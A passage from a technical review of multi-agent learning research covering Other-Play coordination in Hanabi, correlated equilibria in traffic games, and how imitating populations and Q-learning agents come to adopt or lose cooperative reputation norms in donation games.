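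Other-Play changes the training so that an agent can't rely on its partner to break ties in the same way. In each training episode, the program randomly relabels the parts of the game that are interchangeable, and it does so separately for each agent. In the lever game it shuffles the nine levers that pay 1. An agent that always pulls "its" lever among the nine now matches its partner only one time in nine, even during training. The shuffling leaves the tenth lever in place, because no other lever pays 0.9. If the agents share a policy that chooses this lever with probability q, their expected score is

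0.9q² + (1 − q)²/9

This equals 0.11 when q is 0 and reaches its maximum of 0.9 when q is 1. In 30 training runs, Other-Play agents coordinated on the 0.9 lever both with their training partners and with agents they had not trained with. Self-play agents scored 1 in training but failed to coordinate with new partners.

To use Other-Play, the designer has to tell the program which levers are interchangeable. Hu and colleagues suggest that a program could in principle discover such symmetries, but they leave this to later work. Both designers must also have agreed to use Other-Play, since a stranger trained by ordinary self-play would still pull one of the nine levers that give a reward of 1. And the game needs an option that differs from the others. If all ten levers gave a reward of 1, Other-Play could do no better than chance, an average reward of 0.1. Reputation games with two interchangeable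 labels have no obvious counterpart to the 0.9 lever, so it is unclear how much the method would help agents agree on which label means "good".

### Strangers at the card table

Hu and colleagues also tested Other-Play in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Players use a limited number of hints to tell one another about the colours and ranks of their cards, and score up to 25 points by playing cards in the right order. Because hints are scarce, players benefit from giving them extra meanings. In one pair of self-play agents, one agent used a hint about a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", while the other took it to mean "play your second card".

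The researchers started from the Simplified Action Decoder, then the leading self-play method for the game. They trained twelve agents with each of four variants, using different network designs and random seeds. To apply Other-Play, they told the program that the five colours were interchangeable. Some variants had an auxiliary task, in which the agent also learned to predict whether its cards were playable. Cross-play, the test that pairs agents from separate training runs, gave very different scores from self-play:

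| Training method | Score in self-play | Score in cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Standard with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Standard with auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Standard with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

All four variants perform equally well in self-play, so a high score with training partners is weak evidence that a convention will work with anyone else. The auxiliary task alone raised cross-play scores more than Other-Play alone did, perhaps because it led agents to rely on the literal meaning of hints. Colour symmetry was therefore only part of the problem. Even with Other-Play, agents could form private codes, such as using a hint of any colour to request one particular move.

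The Other-Play agent also scored higher with human partners. Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a strong self-play agent, averaging 15.75 points with the first and 9.15 with the second. When games with the same deck were compared, the Other-Play agent scored higher in 15 of 20 cases and tied in two.

*Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that the problem persisted in three-player Hanabi, where Other-Play agents scored 23.98 in self-play but only 17.36 in cross-play, with each player taken from a separate training run. The paper's method first trains agents that use no conventions, then trains further levels of agents that build on them. At every level, the gap between self-play and cross-play was much smaller than for Other-Play.

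An agent's score with unfamiliar partners also depends on how much they differ from it. The self-play agent that the club members faced had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random seed. When network designs differed as well, agents trained with the same auxiliary task averaged 17.65. If small technical differences matter this much, tests that vary only the seed could make a method look better than it is.

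In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) examined whether varying only the random seed is enough to test how well agents play with strangers. They trained Other-Play agents in Yokai, a newer cooperative benchmark, using 22 implementations that differed in details such as network type, learning-rate schedule and number of layers. They discarded the eleven whose agents played poorly even with their own partners. Among the other eleven, agents scored 4.89 with strangers from the same implementation and 4.85 with strangers from a different one, well within the margin of error. At least for Other-Play in this game, varying the seed alone was a reasonable test.

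However, the experiment varied technical details and not the list of symmetries built into the method, so it did not test what would happen if two designers disagreed about which parts of the game were interchangeable. Wolski and colleagues still describe arbitrary conventions that fail with unfamiliar partners as the typical result of standard multi-agent training. They also cite 2025 work by Johannes Forkel and others, which found that how well ordinary self-play agents coordinate with strangers depends on training settings, including how strongly the training rewards randomness in their choices.

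### Traffic lights

In the driving-side game, every agent does the same thing, but two drivers meeting at a crossroads do best if one waits and the other goes. Neither wants to be the one who always waits. Game theorists call this the game of chicken. A shared outside signal can help by indicating which driver should stop and which should go.

Puelma Touzel (2026), in *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas*, works through a version with these payoffs:

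| | Other driver stops | Other driver goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver stops** | 3 | 1 |
| **Driver goes** | 3.5 | 0 |

Without a signal, two drivers who follow the same strategy are in equilibrium only if each stops with probability two-thirds. Each then gets an average payoff of 2.33, and both go and crash in one meeting out of nine.

Now suppose that each driver sees a light. Half the time both lights are red, and otherwise one is red and the other green, with each driver equally likely to get the green. The lights are never both green. If both drivers stop at red and go at green, each earns

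0.5 × 3 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 3.5 = 2.625

This is more than 2.33, but it lasts only if each driver has a reason to obey. A driver who sees green knows that the other sees red and will stop, so going earns 3.5 and stopping earns 3. A driver who sees red knows that the other light is also red with probability two-thirds. Stopping and going then both earn 2.33 on average, so the driver has no reason to disobey. If both lights were red more than half the time, going on red would earn more than stopping. If both were red 40% of the time, stopping on red would earn 2.14 and going would earn 2.00, and the average payoff would be 2.55.

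Game theorists call such an arrangement a correlated equilibrium. A signal suggests an action to each player, and no player can gain by ignoring the suggestion while the others follow theirs. However, a signal does not always make the players better off. With an ordinary traffic light that always shows green to exactly one driver, obeying is still an equilibrium in this example, but the average payoff is 2.25, slightly less than drivers earn with no light.

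Bryce Morsky and Erol Akçay used this idea in 2019 to define social norms, and Puelma Touzel restates their theory in the language of reinforcement learning. A norm consists of a prescription, which is what an agent should do for each signal, and a description, which is what it should expect from the other agent. The description doesn't directly affect the agent's reward, but it determines whether the prescription is reasonable. Stopping at red is reasonable for a driver who expects others to go at green, but not for one who expects them always to stop. Two signals and two actions allow four prescriptions and four descriptions, so there are sixteen possible norms. Morsky and Akçay call a norm consistent if its prescription is a best reply to others who follow the same norm, and they proved that evolutionarily stable norms must be consistent.

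Puelma Touzel then lets a simulated population copy the norms that earn more. When both lights are red half the time, obeying the lights wins from nearly all starting mixtures. The opposite convention, going at red and stopping at green, earns only 1.125 on average because drivers crash whenever both lights are red. As double reds become rarer, the two conventions become more alike, and the opposite one can become stable too. Double reds, like the 0.9 lever, make one convention better than its opposite, so which one wins depends less on chance.

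In this model, the signal is part of the environment. The modeller fixes how often each combination of lights appears and assumes that agents attend to the lights, so agents only choose how to respond. Puelma Touzel also sketches a version in which the signal is the pair of actions from an earlier game, which is closer to reputation because the agents produce the signal themselves. Sugawara (2011) found in *Emergence and Stability of Social Conventions in Conflict Situations* that conventions for settling conflicts emerge through reinforcement learning, but that whether they last depends on the payoffs.

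### When refusing pays

A driving convention is self-enforcing because a driver who keeps right while everyone else keeps left earns −1 instead of 4. In the donation game, the same process of amplification could lead all agents to help one another, but any one agent would still gain by refusing.

Shoham and Tennenholtz also tried their rule on a prisoner's dilemma. They proved that it would eventually lead all agents to cooperate, but in simulations it was too slow to be very useful in practice. Cooperation could last only because the rule involves no exploration. In a population of cooperators, no agent tries defecting, so none learns that defecting against a cooperator gives a payoff of 3, while mutual cooperation gives 1. Q-learners, which occasionally act at random, would discover this.

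A traffic light works in the game of chicken because each driver's best action depends on what the other is about to do, and the light provides information about that. Such information cannot make helping the best reply in a single donation game, because refusing is better whatever the partner does. Mutual refusal is therefore the only correlated equilibrium.

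## Imitating populations that choose their own assessment rules

In evolutionary models, agents copy others that earn more. Xu and colleagues tested whether copying can produce a cooperative norm when agents choose both how they act and how they judge others. It almost never does in their model, because an agent that judges badly earns as much as one that judges well.

### Copying the successful

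Each agent in the model carries one of four action rules and one of 16 assessment rules. Random pairs of agents play the two-sided donation game. One member of each pair then uses its own assessment rule to assign the other a new label, which the whole population sees. By default, there are 50 agents and the benefit-to-cost ratio b/c is 5. An agent that intends to help fails 8% of the time. Agents make mistakes in judging their partners 1% of the time, and the community records another 1% of labels incorrectly.

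Strategies change much more slowly than labels. Once the labels have settled into a stable pattern, the model calculates what each type of agent earns on average. An agent then compares its payoff with that of a randomly chosen role model and copies the role model's whole strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

where Δ is how much more the role model earns. If the two earn the same, the agent copies half the time. If the role model earns 1 more, the probability rises to 73%, and if it earns 1 less, it falls to 27%. Now and then an agent adopts a random strategy instead.

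Xu and colleagues assume that these experiments are so rare that each new strategy either takes over or dies out before the next one appears, so the population almost always uses a single strategy. For every pair of strategies, they calculate the probability that one would spread from a single individual to an entire population using the other. They then use these probabilities to work out how much of the time the population would spend with each strategy in the long run.

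They compared the results with the model in Santos, Santos and Pacheco (2016), *Social Norms of Cooperation in Small-Scale Societies*, where everyone judges by the same imposed rule and agents copy only action rules. In that model, only two of the 16 assessment rules, Stern Judging and Simple Standing, support cooperation, and the better of the two gives a cooperation rate of about 0.83.

When agents chose their own assessment rules, cooperation reached only 7% of the best imposed level in the smallest populations and about 3% in populations of more than 50, where agents helped in only two or three decisions out of a hundred. Under an imposed rule, larger populations cooperated more. Raising the benefit of help made little difference when agents chose their own rules. Strategies that always refuse to help took up more than 80% of the long-run distribution, and no assessment rule was much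 more common than the others.

### How a good norm drifts away

Cooperation collapses in two steps, because refusers can't defeat a good norm directly. Eight of the 64 strategies repel a lone agent that always refuses. These are the four discriminators that judge by Stern Judging, Simple Standing, Image Scoring or Shunning, and their four mirror conventions.

Suppose that all 50 agents are discriminators and judge by Stern Judging. One of them switches to an assessment rule that labels everyone good, but keeps its action rule. It still helps agents labelled good and refuses those labelled bad, and its own label still depends on how the other 49 judge it, so it earns practically the same as they do. Agents then copy or abandon the new rule by chance, so the number using it changes at random (neutral drift) until it reaches 0 or 50. Each of the 50 agents is equally likely to be the one whose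 rule spreads to everyone, so the new rule takes over with probability 1/50. Labels become less informative as it spreads, but this affects agents with either rule alike, so selection doesn't favour Stern Judging.

Once the new rule has taken over, every agent is labelled good whatever it does. Ignoring errors, an agent that always refuses now earns 5 per meeting while the others earn 4, so refusal spreads. Cooperation is then hard to restore because universal refusal is stable.

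Xu and colleagues compare a reputation system to a public good because everyone benefits from accurate labels, but nobody is penalized for making them less accurate. In their model, the system decays even though accurate reporting doesn't reduce an agent's payoff.

The decay may be slow. An agent that experiments picks from 63 other strategies, 15 of which change only its assessment rule. If all 15 were exactly neutral, about one experiment in 210 would end with a different assessment rule taking over. The 3% figure describes the very long run, not how long a good norm would survive once agents had reached it. A training run could end before drift did much damage. The calculation also depends on experiments being rare. Based on work on imposed norms, the researchers argue that more experimentation would not help, but they did not test this with agents free to choose their own assessment rules.

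### Shorter menus of rules

Xu and colleagues then limited the choice to two or three assessment rules, while leaving all four action rules available. Some of these menus restored a good deal of cooperation:

| Assessment rules on the menu | Cooperation rate | Share of best imposed level |
|---|---|---|
| Stern Judging, Simple Standing | 0.71 | 85% |
| Stern Judging, Simple Standing, Shunning | 0.38 | 46% |
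| Stern Judging, Simple Standing, Image Scoring | 0.30 | 36% |
| Stern Judging, Image Scoring | 0.30 | 36% |
| Stern Judging, Shunning | 0.29 | 34% |
| Stern Judging, Simple Standing, mirror of Shunning | 0.20 | 23% |

The researchers attribute the pattern to similarity between the rules. Rules that differ in few of the four possible cases assign much the same labels, so agents can mix them without confusion. Stern Judging and Simple Standing differ only on an agent that helps a bad partner. Discriminators never do this in the model, because errors can turn help into refusal but not the reverse. Drift from one rule to the other therefore changes almost nothing while everyone discriminates. Image Scoring and Shunning label an agent bad for refusing a bad partner, which discriminators do whenever they meet one. They meet bad partners regularly because 8% of intended help fails.

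However, the number of differences is only a rough guide. Image Scoring and Simple Standing also differ in only one case, but together they fell short of the 0.2 the researchers required for inclusion in their list. Image Scoring and Stern Judging differ in two cases and reached 0.30. This may be because Image Scoring and Simple Standing both approve of helping bad partners. Neither rule discourages agents that help everyone, whom refusers can exploit.

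The last row of the table shows that mixing conventions reduces cooperation. The mirror of Shunning gives a 0 to agents that help a partner labelled 0 and a 1 to everyone else, so 0 is its good label. Replacing ordinary Shunning with this mirror among the available rules cuts cooperation from 0.38 to 0.20.

The 85% result is weak evidence that a norm can emerge. The agents could choose only between two rules already known to work when imposed, so the designers had supplied most of the norm.

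### When a judge acts on its own opinions

Labels in this model are public, so an agent's assessment rule has almost no effect on whom that agent helps. If agents keep private opinions instead, each agent's rule determines whom it helps and therefore how much payoff it gives up. Selection can then act on assessment rules directly.

*A norm knockout method on indirect reciprocity to reveal indispensable norms* (Yamamoto, Okada and colleagues, 2017) simulated 500 agents with private opinions and all 16 assessment rules. After every 500 rounds, each agent built a new rule by combining entries from the rules of two agents, with higher earners more likely to be copied. Cooperation emerged even in populations that began by calling everyone bad. In runs without errors, Shunning typically drove out agents that condemned everyone. Stern Judging then displaced Shunning, and cooperation rose abruptly.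 Once most agents were helping, more tolerant rules such as Simple Standing took over.

The researchers also removed one rule at a time to see what each contributed. Cooperation never developed when either Shunning or Image Scoring was missing, although both rules were uncommon once cooperation was established. With the shorter menus, however, adding either rule to Stern Judging and Simple Standing reduced cooperation. A rule that disrupts an existing norm may therefore still be necessary for that norm to develop.

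But Yamamoto and colleagues used an easier test than Xu and colleagues did. All their agents were discriminators, so an agent could refuse everyone only by judging everyone bad. Each generation began with all agents holding good opinions of one another, and the error rates were zero or 0.1%.

In *The evolution of moral rules in a model of indirect reciprocity*, Perret, Krellner and Han (2021) compared 258 distinct strategies in an infinitely large population with private opinions. Without errors, 15 cooperative strategies resisted every possible newcomer, whether opinions were mostly good or mostly bad at the start, but with errors only the strategy of always refusing did. These 15 may still be vulnerable to drift, since the researchers assumed that a newcomer earning exactly as much as the residents dies out.

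How agents act can also drift. *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (2024) shows that when private opinions are independent of one another, no norm can keep out agents that help at random. Such an agent can ignore reputations, help as often as the residents do, and receive as much help in return. The result leaves open whether a mixture of several strategies could sustain cooperation.

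### A search through 2,080 strategies

The largest study of this kind is Murase and Hilbe (2024), *Computational evolution of social norms in well-mixed and group-structured populations*. It covers all 2,080 distinct strategies that combine an action rule with an assessment rule that can take both agents' reputations into account. The model's 50 agents all watch every act of help or refusal, but each forms its own opinion of it and sometimes makes mistakes. Murase and Hilbe used a supercomputer to run about 550 million simulations of a million donation games each, to find out how every strategy fares against every other.

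When agents could choose only among the 36 simplest strategies, which ignore the donor's own reputation, they hardly cooperated. With all 2,080 strategies available, cooperation stayed below 20%.

Simple Standing sustains a high level of cooperation in a population that already uses it, but it spreads little when its few followers are among players who refuse to help. These refusers gain good reputations by refusing one another, so the followers help them.

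L1, one of the leading eight, avoids this problem. Agents that follow L1 always approve of helping and condemn refusing, unless a good agent refuses a bad one. Refusers therefore stay bad when they refuse one another, and followers of L1 give them little help. As a result, L1 can invade a population of refusers.

L1 doesn't last either. When nearly everyone cooperates, unconditional helpers earn almost as much as followers of L1, and mistaken opinions don't affect whom they help. These helpers can take over by near-neutral drift, after which refusers exploit them and the cycle starts again. In this model the action rule drifts, whereas in the model with public labels the assessment rule did.

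### Competition between groups

Murase and Hilbe found much more cooperation when they divided the population into many groups of 50. Agents played only within their own group and usually copied other members of it. Occasionally they copied someone from another group or tried a random strategy. Almost full cooperation evolved over a wide range of benefits and error rates when all 2,080 strategies were available, but cooperation usually remained below 50% when only the 36 simplest were.

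In a typical run, most groups refused to help at first, then more and more switched to L1 or a close variant. Members of cooperative groups earned more, so agents in other groups tended to copy them. A small share of groups continued to refuse, which kept unconditional helpers from taking over everywhere. This required enough groups for different strategies to coexist.

Among these models, this one gives the best evidence that imitation can produce a norm. The simulations began with an equal share of every strategy, and agents could change both how they judged and how they acted. The designers didn't impose a norm on any group, but they did divide the agents into groups and limit who could copy whom.

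In the earlier simulations of 64 tribes by Pacheco and colleagues, all members of a tribe shared one assessment rule, and individuals copied only action rules. After a conflict, the losing tribe's assessment rule moved towards the winner's, one entry at a time. The researchers ran 500 simulations for each value of b, and Stern Judging prevailed under every model of conflict they tried, including a direct comparison of average payoffs and a war of attrition. A tribe with a poor norm earned less and was more likely to lose a conflict. But no individual could adopt a worse assessment rule than the rest of its tribe, which is what destroys cooperation in the model of Xu and colleagues. The tribal simulations are therefore better evidence about which shared norm wins than about how a group comes to share one.

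Kessinger, Tarnita and Plotkin (2022), in *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment*, let individuals choose their group. Each "gossip group" shares one assessment rule and one set of opinions about the whole population, and agents switch to the other group if its members earn more. From an even split between two groups, group 1 grows if

(b − c)(g₁₁ − g₂₂) + (b + c)(g₁₂ − g₂₁) > 0

where g₁₂ is the share of group 1 that group 2 considers good, and the other terms follow the same pattern. The first part compares what the groups earn from their own members. The second part compares how much help each group gets from the other.

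Suppose group 1 uses Stern Judging, group 2 uses Simple Standing, and b is 5. Both groups consider 96% of their own members good, so the first part is zero. The Simple Standing group approves of 83% of the other group, but the Stern Judging group approves of only 75%. The second part is 6 × 0.08 = 0.48, so the Stern Judging group grows because it receives more help from the other group than it gives.

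Stern Judging could win from a minority against each of the other three rules, except against Shunning when b was 2. Against Image Scoring it won from any starting size, but against the other two it needed a large enough initial minority. When both groups used the same rule, the larger group usually won, just as the more common side of the road usually wins in the driving game. In the main analysis of norm competition, every agent was a discriminator, so refusers could not exploit a change of norm. *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback* uses the same simplification and also finds that the outcome depends on the groups' starting sizes.

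The success of Stern Judging depends on shared opinions. When Kessinger and colleagues let agents choose a norm and form their own opinions, Stern Judging did poorly and Simple Standing beat the other rules. Murase and Hilbe also found Stern Judging ineffective when opinions are private.

### Judging by the standard one follows

In October 2026, Peña, Garcia and Handfield published *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*, a much larger search for stable norms. Two of the three had worked on the 2019 model of free choice. In the new study, assessment rules could depend on both agents' labels and both agents' actions. This allows 65,536 assessment rules, which make 1,048,576 combinations when paired with the 16 action rules. The researchers tested these combinations in prisoner's dilemmas, games of chicken and stag hunts.

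A cluster of 1,024 combinations was both highly cooperative and highly stable. In each, good agents help good partners and refuse bad ones, and the assessment rule is "consistent" with the action rule, meaning that as long as the partner behaves as prescribed, an agent earns a good label by following the action rule and a bad label by departing from it. Stern Judging and Consistent Standing are the only members of the leading eight that meet this condition. The other six are stable in prisoner's dilemmas, including the donation game, but can fail in the other games.

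The search tested stability, not emergence, because newcomers could change how they acted but not how they judged. Consistency fixes only eight of an assessment rule's 16 entries. The other eight apply when the partner has broken the norm, and they are never used if agents make no errors in acting. Each action rule therefore has 256 consistent assessment rules that produce exactly the same payoffs. Selection doesn't favor any of them over the others, so a population has room to drift among them.

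### Copying others and learning from one's own payoffs

Xu and colleagues suggest that imitation and reinforcement learning behave similarly in the long run. But imitation requires information about another agent's rewards and strategy, whereas reinforcement learning requires only the agent's own rewards.

Imitation also removes two difficulties that self-play agents face. When a strategy spreads by copying, its assessment rule and action rule spread together, so the population comes to agree on what the labels mean. Separate learners have to reach that agreement through their own experience, as in the Q-learning experiments of Anastassacos and colleagues. Imitators also compare long-run average payoffs, which already include the later benefits of a good reputation. A self-play learner has to discover that giving up 1 unit of payoff to help someone now leads others to help it later.

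Drift probably also differs between imitating populations and independent learners. In an imitating population, a useless assessment rule can spread from one agent to all the others. Independent learners don't copy one another, so if their rewards barely depend on how they judge, each agent's judgements can drift in a different direction. The agents would then probably disagree about what the labels mean, rather than share a useless rule.

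## Q-learning agents that learn to judge and to act

In the imitation models, an agent can copy the whole strategy of an agent that earns more. Anastassacos and colleagues used Q-learners that could not copy each other. Each had to learn from its own rewards how to treat labelled partners and, in a second experiment, how to label others. The agents managed neither without help, and the help that eventually worked supplied much of the norm in advance.

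### Ten learners under an imposed rule

In the first experiment, a central authority labelled everyone by Stern Judging, with one label in a thousand wrong, and ten agents learned only whom to help. They met in random pairs and played the two-sided donation game for 10,000 episodes, which gave each agent about 400,000 encounters. The discount factor was 0.99, so agents valued later rewards almost as much as immediate ones, and they acted at random 10% of the time throughout training. The researchers ran each condition 20 times and inferred the level of cooperation from the average payoff in the second half of training, since each act of help adds b − c to the total payoff.

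With b = 5 and c = 1, agents cooperated barely more than under an ineffective rule. Even with b = 10, cooperation reached only about 40%. Imitation models predict about 70% for ten agents at b = 5, so Anastassacos and colleagues concluded that such models overestimate how much cooperation a reputation system produces among individual learners.

They traced the failure to two coordination problems. Agents have to agree on which label deserves help and, if nobody imposes an assessment rule, on which conduct earns which label. Both problems have several stable solutions, some of which involve no cooperation. An imposed rule solves only the second problem, so these agents didn't learn to use a good norm even though one was available.

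### Seeding the population

One remedy was to replace some learners with "seeds", agents that always help partners labelled 1 and refuse those labelled 0. With b = 5 and Stern Judging imposed, cooperation rose abruptly once two of the ten agents were seeds. This agrees with the simple model, in which helping is worthwhile once more than a fifth of an agent's partners discriminate. Two seeds make up 22% of a learner's nine possible partners, while one makes up only 11%. The same proportion of seeds was enough in populations of other sizes.

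The learners adopted the seeds' action rule. Helping everyone did not last, because under Stern Judging an agent loses its good label by helping a bad partner. The mirror rule, under which agents help partners labelled 0, also disappeared. The seeds therefore made one label worth having and determined which one.

### A reward for treating oneself well

The other remedy was an "introspective" reward. After each encounter, the program worked out what the agent would have earned against a copy of itself with the same label, and mixed this amount into the reward:

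R = αU + (1 − α)S

U is the payoff from the real encounter and S is the payoff from the simulated one. In this formula, a larger α means less introspection, but the paper's text describes it as meaning more. The paper also gives the best α as 0.8 in one place and 0.6 in another.

With Stern Judging imposed and b = 5, introspection raised cooperation to as much as 75%. Part of the reason is that it makes helping profitable even without reputation. Let w be the weight on the simulated payoff. When an agent and its partner have the same label, the agent's policy calls for the same action in the real encounter and the simulated one. If the agent changes that action from refusing to helping, it loses c in the real encounter and gains b − c in the simulated one, so its reward changes by

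(1 − w)(−c) + w(b − c) = wb − c

With b = 5 and c = 1, helping gains the agent 5w − 1, which is positive when w exceeds 0.2. When α is 0.6, w is 0.4 according to the formula but 0.6 according to the prose, so the gain is either 1 or 2. Anastassacos and colleagues compare the bonus to assortment, the tendency of similar individuals to interact, which also makes cooperation beneficial in evolutionary models.

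At the best setting, almost 90% of the learned strategies were conditional, but the agents sometimes disagreed about which label to help. Under Stern Judging, this disagreement creates two factions. An agent that helps partners labelled 1 and refuses those labelled 0 always earns a 1, while an agent that does the opposite always earns a 0, so each helps its own faction and refuses the other. If eight of ten agents belong to one faction, only 64% of random pairs help each other. Agents in the smaller faction would receive more help if they switched, but the introspective bonus is the same in both factions, so it weakens this incentive.

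Seeds can break the tie. When they made up only 5% of the population and α was 0.6, cooperation reached at least 90%. This is close to the maximum, because agents that act at random 10% of the time sometimes refuse a good partner and then lose help themselves. The population in this result must have had at least 20 agents, since 5% of ten is less than one agent.

### When the agents also judge

In the second experiment, no authority assigned the labels. After each encounter, a randomly chosen third agent gave each participant a 0 or a 1, based on what that participant had done and on its partner's label. Agents received no reward for judging. The results were much worse:

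| Help from the designers | Stern Judging imposed | Agents judge for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| None | Little cooperation at b = 5 | Agents learn to refuse everyone |
| Seeds only | Reliable cooperation with 20% seeds | 30% cooperation with 50% seeds |
| Introspection only | Up to 75% cooperation | Better than seeds alone, but agents don't coordinate |
| Both | At least 90% with 5% seeds | 80% with 50% seeds |

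The populations of imitating agents that Xu and colleagues studied could hold a good norm for a while and then drift away from it. These Q-learning agents never reached a good norm without help.

Seeds alone had a weak effect, probably because they give labels a meaning but give no one a reason to judge well. With five seeds among ten agents, a learner labelled 1 receives at least 5 × 5/9 = 2.78 more per encounter than one labelled 0. Helping would therefore have been worthwhile if it raised a learner's chance of a 1 by more than 0.36, which even moderately accurate judges would have ensured. Cooperation among the learners reached only 30%, so their judgements were probably too uninformative for that.

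With 50% seeds and introspection, the agents coordinated on Image Scoring about 75% of the time, and learned to help good partners and refuse bad ones. A judge picking one of the 16 assessment rules at random would choose Image Scoring about 6% of the time, so this agreement was far above chance. The designers had not chosen this rule, and had imposed a different one in the first experiment, which makes this result the study's best evidence that the agents found part of a norm themselves.

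How they found it is less clear. Anastassacos and colleagues suggest that the seeds kept the learners from settling on refusal, which gave them time to learn to assign meaningful labels. But seeds made up half of the possible third-party judges, and the paper does not specify how they judged.

The paper also describes Image Scoring combined with discrimination as a stable equilibrium, which conflicts with the standard result that donors under this rule do better by helping bad partners too. The seeds could not learn, so they kept refusing bad partners even though this damaged their own labels. The paper does not report any test in which the seeds were removed after training, so the experiment doesn't show whether the learners would have kept the norm on their own.

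### Q-learners that do cooperate under Stern Judging

Smit and Santos (2024), in *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, obtained a better result with an imposed rule. They were mainly interested in fairness between social groups, so they divided 50 Q-learners into a majority of 45 and a minority of 5. Only one agent in each encounter was a donor, and it saw the recipient's label and whether they belonged to the same group. With b = 10 and c = 1, the average cooperation rates over 50 runs were:

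| Imposed rule | Predicted by stability analysis | Reached by Q-learners |
|---|---|---|
| Stern Judging | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| Simple Standing | 0.97 | 0.09 |
| Shunning | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Image Scoring | 0.00 | 0.10 |

Stern Judging reached 0.65, well below the predicted 0.97, although the paper's conclusion describes it as consistently close to the predicted level. Exploration explains only part of the gap, because with the error rates used here, a population of discriminators that acts at random 10% of the time would still help in about 88% of encounters.

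The low figure for Simple Standing is surprising because stability analysis does not distinguish it from Stern Judging. A likely reason is that learners have less incentive to refuse bad partners under Simple Standing, because an agent that helps them keeps its good label.

The contrast with the 2021 study is smaller than it first appears. At the same benefit-to-cost ratio of 10, cooperation was about 40% in one study and 65% in the other. Smit and Santos also found that, at lower ratios, cooperation was less likely and depended heavily on the agents' initial Q-values. Starting some agents with a discriminator's Q-values helped, although these agents kept learning, unlike seeds.

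### Which differences could explain the gap

Two other studies help narrow down the causes. *Learning Fair Cooperation in Systems of Indirect Reciprocity* (2023) describes an earlier version of Smit and Santos's model. *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chiva Gil, 2026) summarises a doctoral project aimed at explaining the pessimistic results of both earlier groups.

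| Study | Agents | b/c | Labels in the Q-table | Learning rate | Cooperation under Stern Judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anastassacos and colleagues | 10 | 5 and 10 | partner's | 0.01 | little at 5, about 40% at 10 |
| Smit and Santos, 2023 | 50 | 8 | partner's | 0.01 | high |
| Smit and Santos, 2024 | 50 | 10 | partner's | 0.1 | 65% |
| Chiva Gil | 500 | 2 to 8 | partner's and own | not stated | high |

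Shorter training can't explain the poor result in 2021, since each of those agents had about 40 times as many encounters as the agents in the 2024 study. A low learning rate alone doesn't explain it, because the 2023 agents had the same rate and learned to cooperate. The two-sided game doesn't rule out cooperation either, as Chiva Gil's agents also played it.

The agents' starting Q-values may affect whether they learn to cooperate. In the 2023 version, all Q-values began near 8, the full benefit of being helped. A successful cooperator could expect only about 3.5 in that model, so both actions turned out worse than estimated, and agents kept trying both early on. Under these conditions, Simple Standing and even Shunning led to high cooperation, and only Image Scoring failed. The 2021 paper doesn't give its starting values.

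The most promising explanation is how agents connect an act of help with the reward it later brings. Smit and Santos built this connection into the learning rule. A donor subtracts the cost from its estimate for helping, as usual. When an agent is later a recipient, it credits whatever it receives to its own most recent act as a donor. An agent acts as donor and as recipient about equally often, so each estimate becomes an average of what the act cost and what came back. In terms of J, the effect of conduct on labels, and D, the effect of labels on conduct, the estimates for helping and refusing then differ by about

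(bJD − c)/2

This is half the gain from helping in the simple model, so each agent directly compares the cost of helping with its later benefit. The method works because an agent's label depends only on its latest act. The designers therefore supplied both the assessment rule and some knowledge of how reputation works.

Smit and Santos regard the two-sided game of the 2021 study as easier to learn, because agents give and receive help in the same encounter. But the help an agent receives depends on the label it earned in an earlier encounter. The 2021 paper describes a Q-table whose states contain only the partner's label. If that is accurate, standard Q-learning can't properly credit an agent's actions for improving its own label.

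In a population of discriminators, an agent with a good label that meets a good partner earns 4 if it helps and 5 if it refuses. The learning rule then adds the discounted value of the next situation. If the table records only the partner's label, that value is the same either way, because the agent's conduct does not affect whom it meets next. Refusing therefore looks better by 1, however much weight the agent gives to the future. If the table also records the agent's own label, the next situation is worth 5 more after helping than after refusing, so helping is better by 0.99 × 5 − 1 = 3.95.

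An agent with the smaller table could still learn that it earns more during periods when it mostly helps, but that signal is much noisier. The description may also be incomplete, since the paper's general model lets agents see both labels. Cooperation rose at almost exactly the number of seeds where a good label starts to bring an agent more than it gives up to earn the label, which suggests that the agents did somehow learn from the later benefit.

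Chiva Gil's results support this explanation but don't prove it. The 500 agents saw both labels and cooperated under Stern Judging and Simple Standing, but not under Image Scoring, Shunning or a rule that labeled everyone bad. Chiva Gil attributes the difference from earlier work to the learning algorithm and to how the program represents the agent's situation. However, the summary doesn't report a run where agents couldn't see their own label, so it is unclear how much each factor contributed.

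### How noise can help

In Chiva Gil's simulations, discriminators and refusers competed at first. Once enough agents discriminated, the whole population shifted rapidly towards cooperation. This shift took fewer discriminators under Stern Judging than under Simple Standing, which is consistent with the large gap between the two rules in the 2024 study.

The way agents updated their Q-values affected whether they reached the tipping point. Cooperation emerged more easily when updates were noisy, and when estimates changed more for actions that agents took more often. Processing stored encounters one at a time instead of averaging them can produce this second condition, because an action taken ten times then gets ten corrections rather than one.

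Geng and colleagues also find that noise can help learners stop refusing to cooperate. They analysed two Q-learners that played a stag hunt and updated their estimates after each batch of encounters. In small batches, a few lucky outcomes can make cooperation look better than it is, and both learners may then switch to it. In larger batches, this luck averages out. They derive a formula for the average wait before cooperation when batches are large and exploration is rare. With the payoffs and learning rate from their simulations, the formula implies that adding ten encounters to a batch makes the wait about 500 times longer.

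Noise can therefore either hinder or help cooperation. When few agents use the labels, it makes the small benefit of helping hard to detect. But it can also push agents into cooperating by accident, and once enough of them discriminate, the benefit is large and easy to detect. The formula describes only two learners, though, and in a large population many agents would have to make the same lucky mistake at about the same time, so this accidental push toward cooperation may be much weaker.

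In the same study, 100 agents that started out refusing everyone learned to help good partners under Image Scoring with b = 5. Their batches had 64 encounters and their exploration rate fell from 100% to 1%, whereas the 2021 agents explored 10% of the time throughout. This difference in exploration may also explain the better result, although Geng and colleagues had set the agents in advance to refuse bad partners.

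### Reputation inside the learning rule

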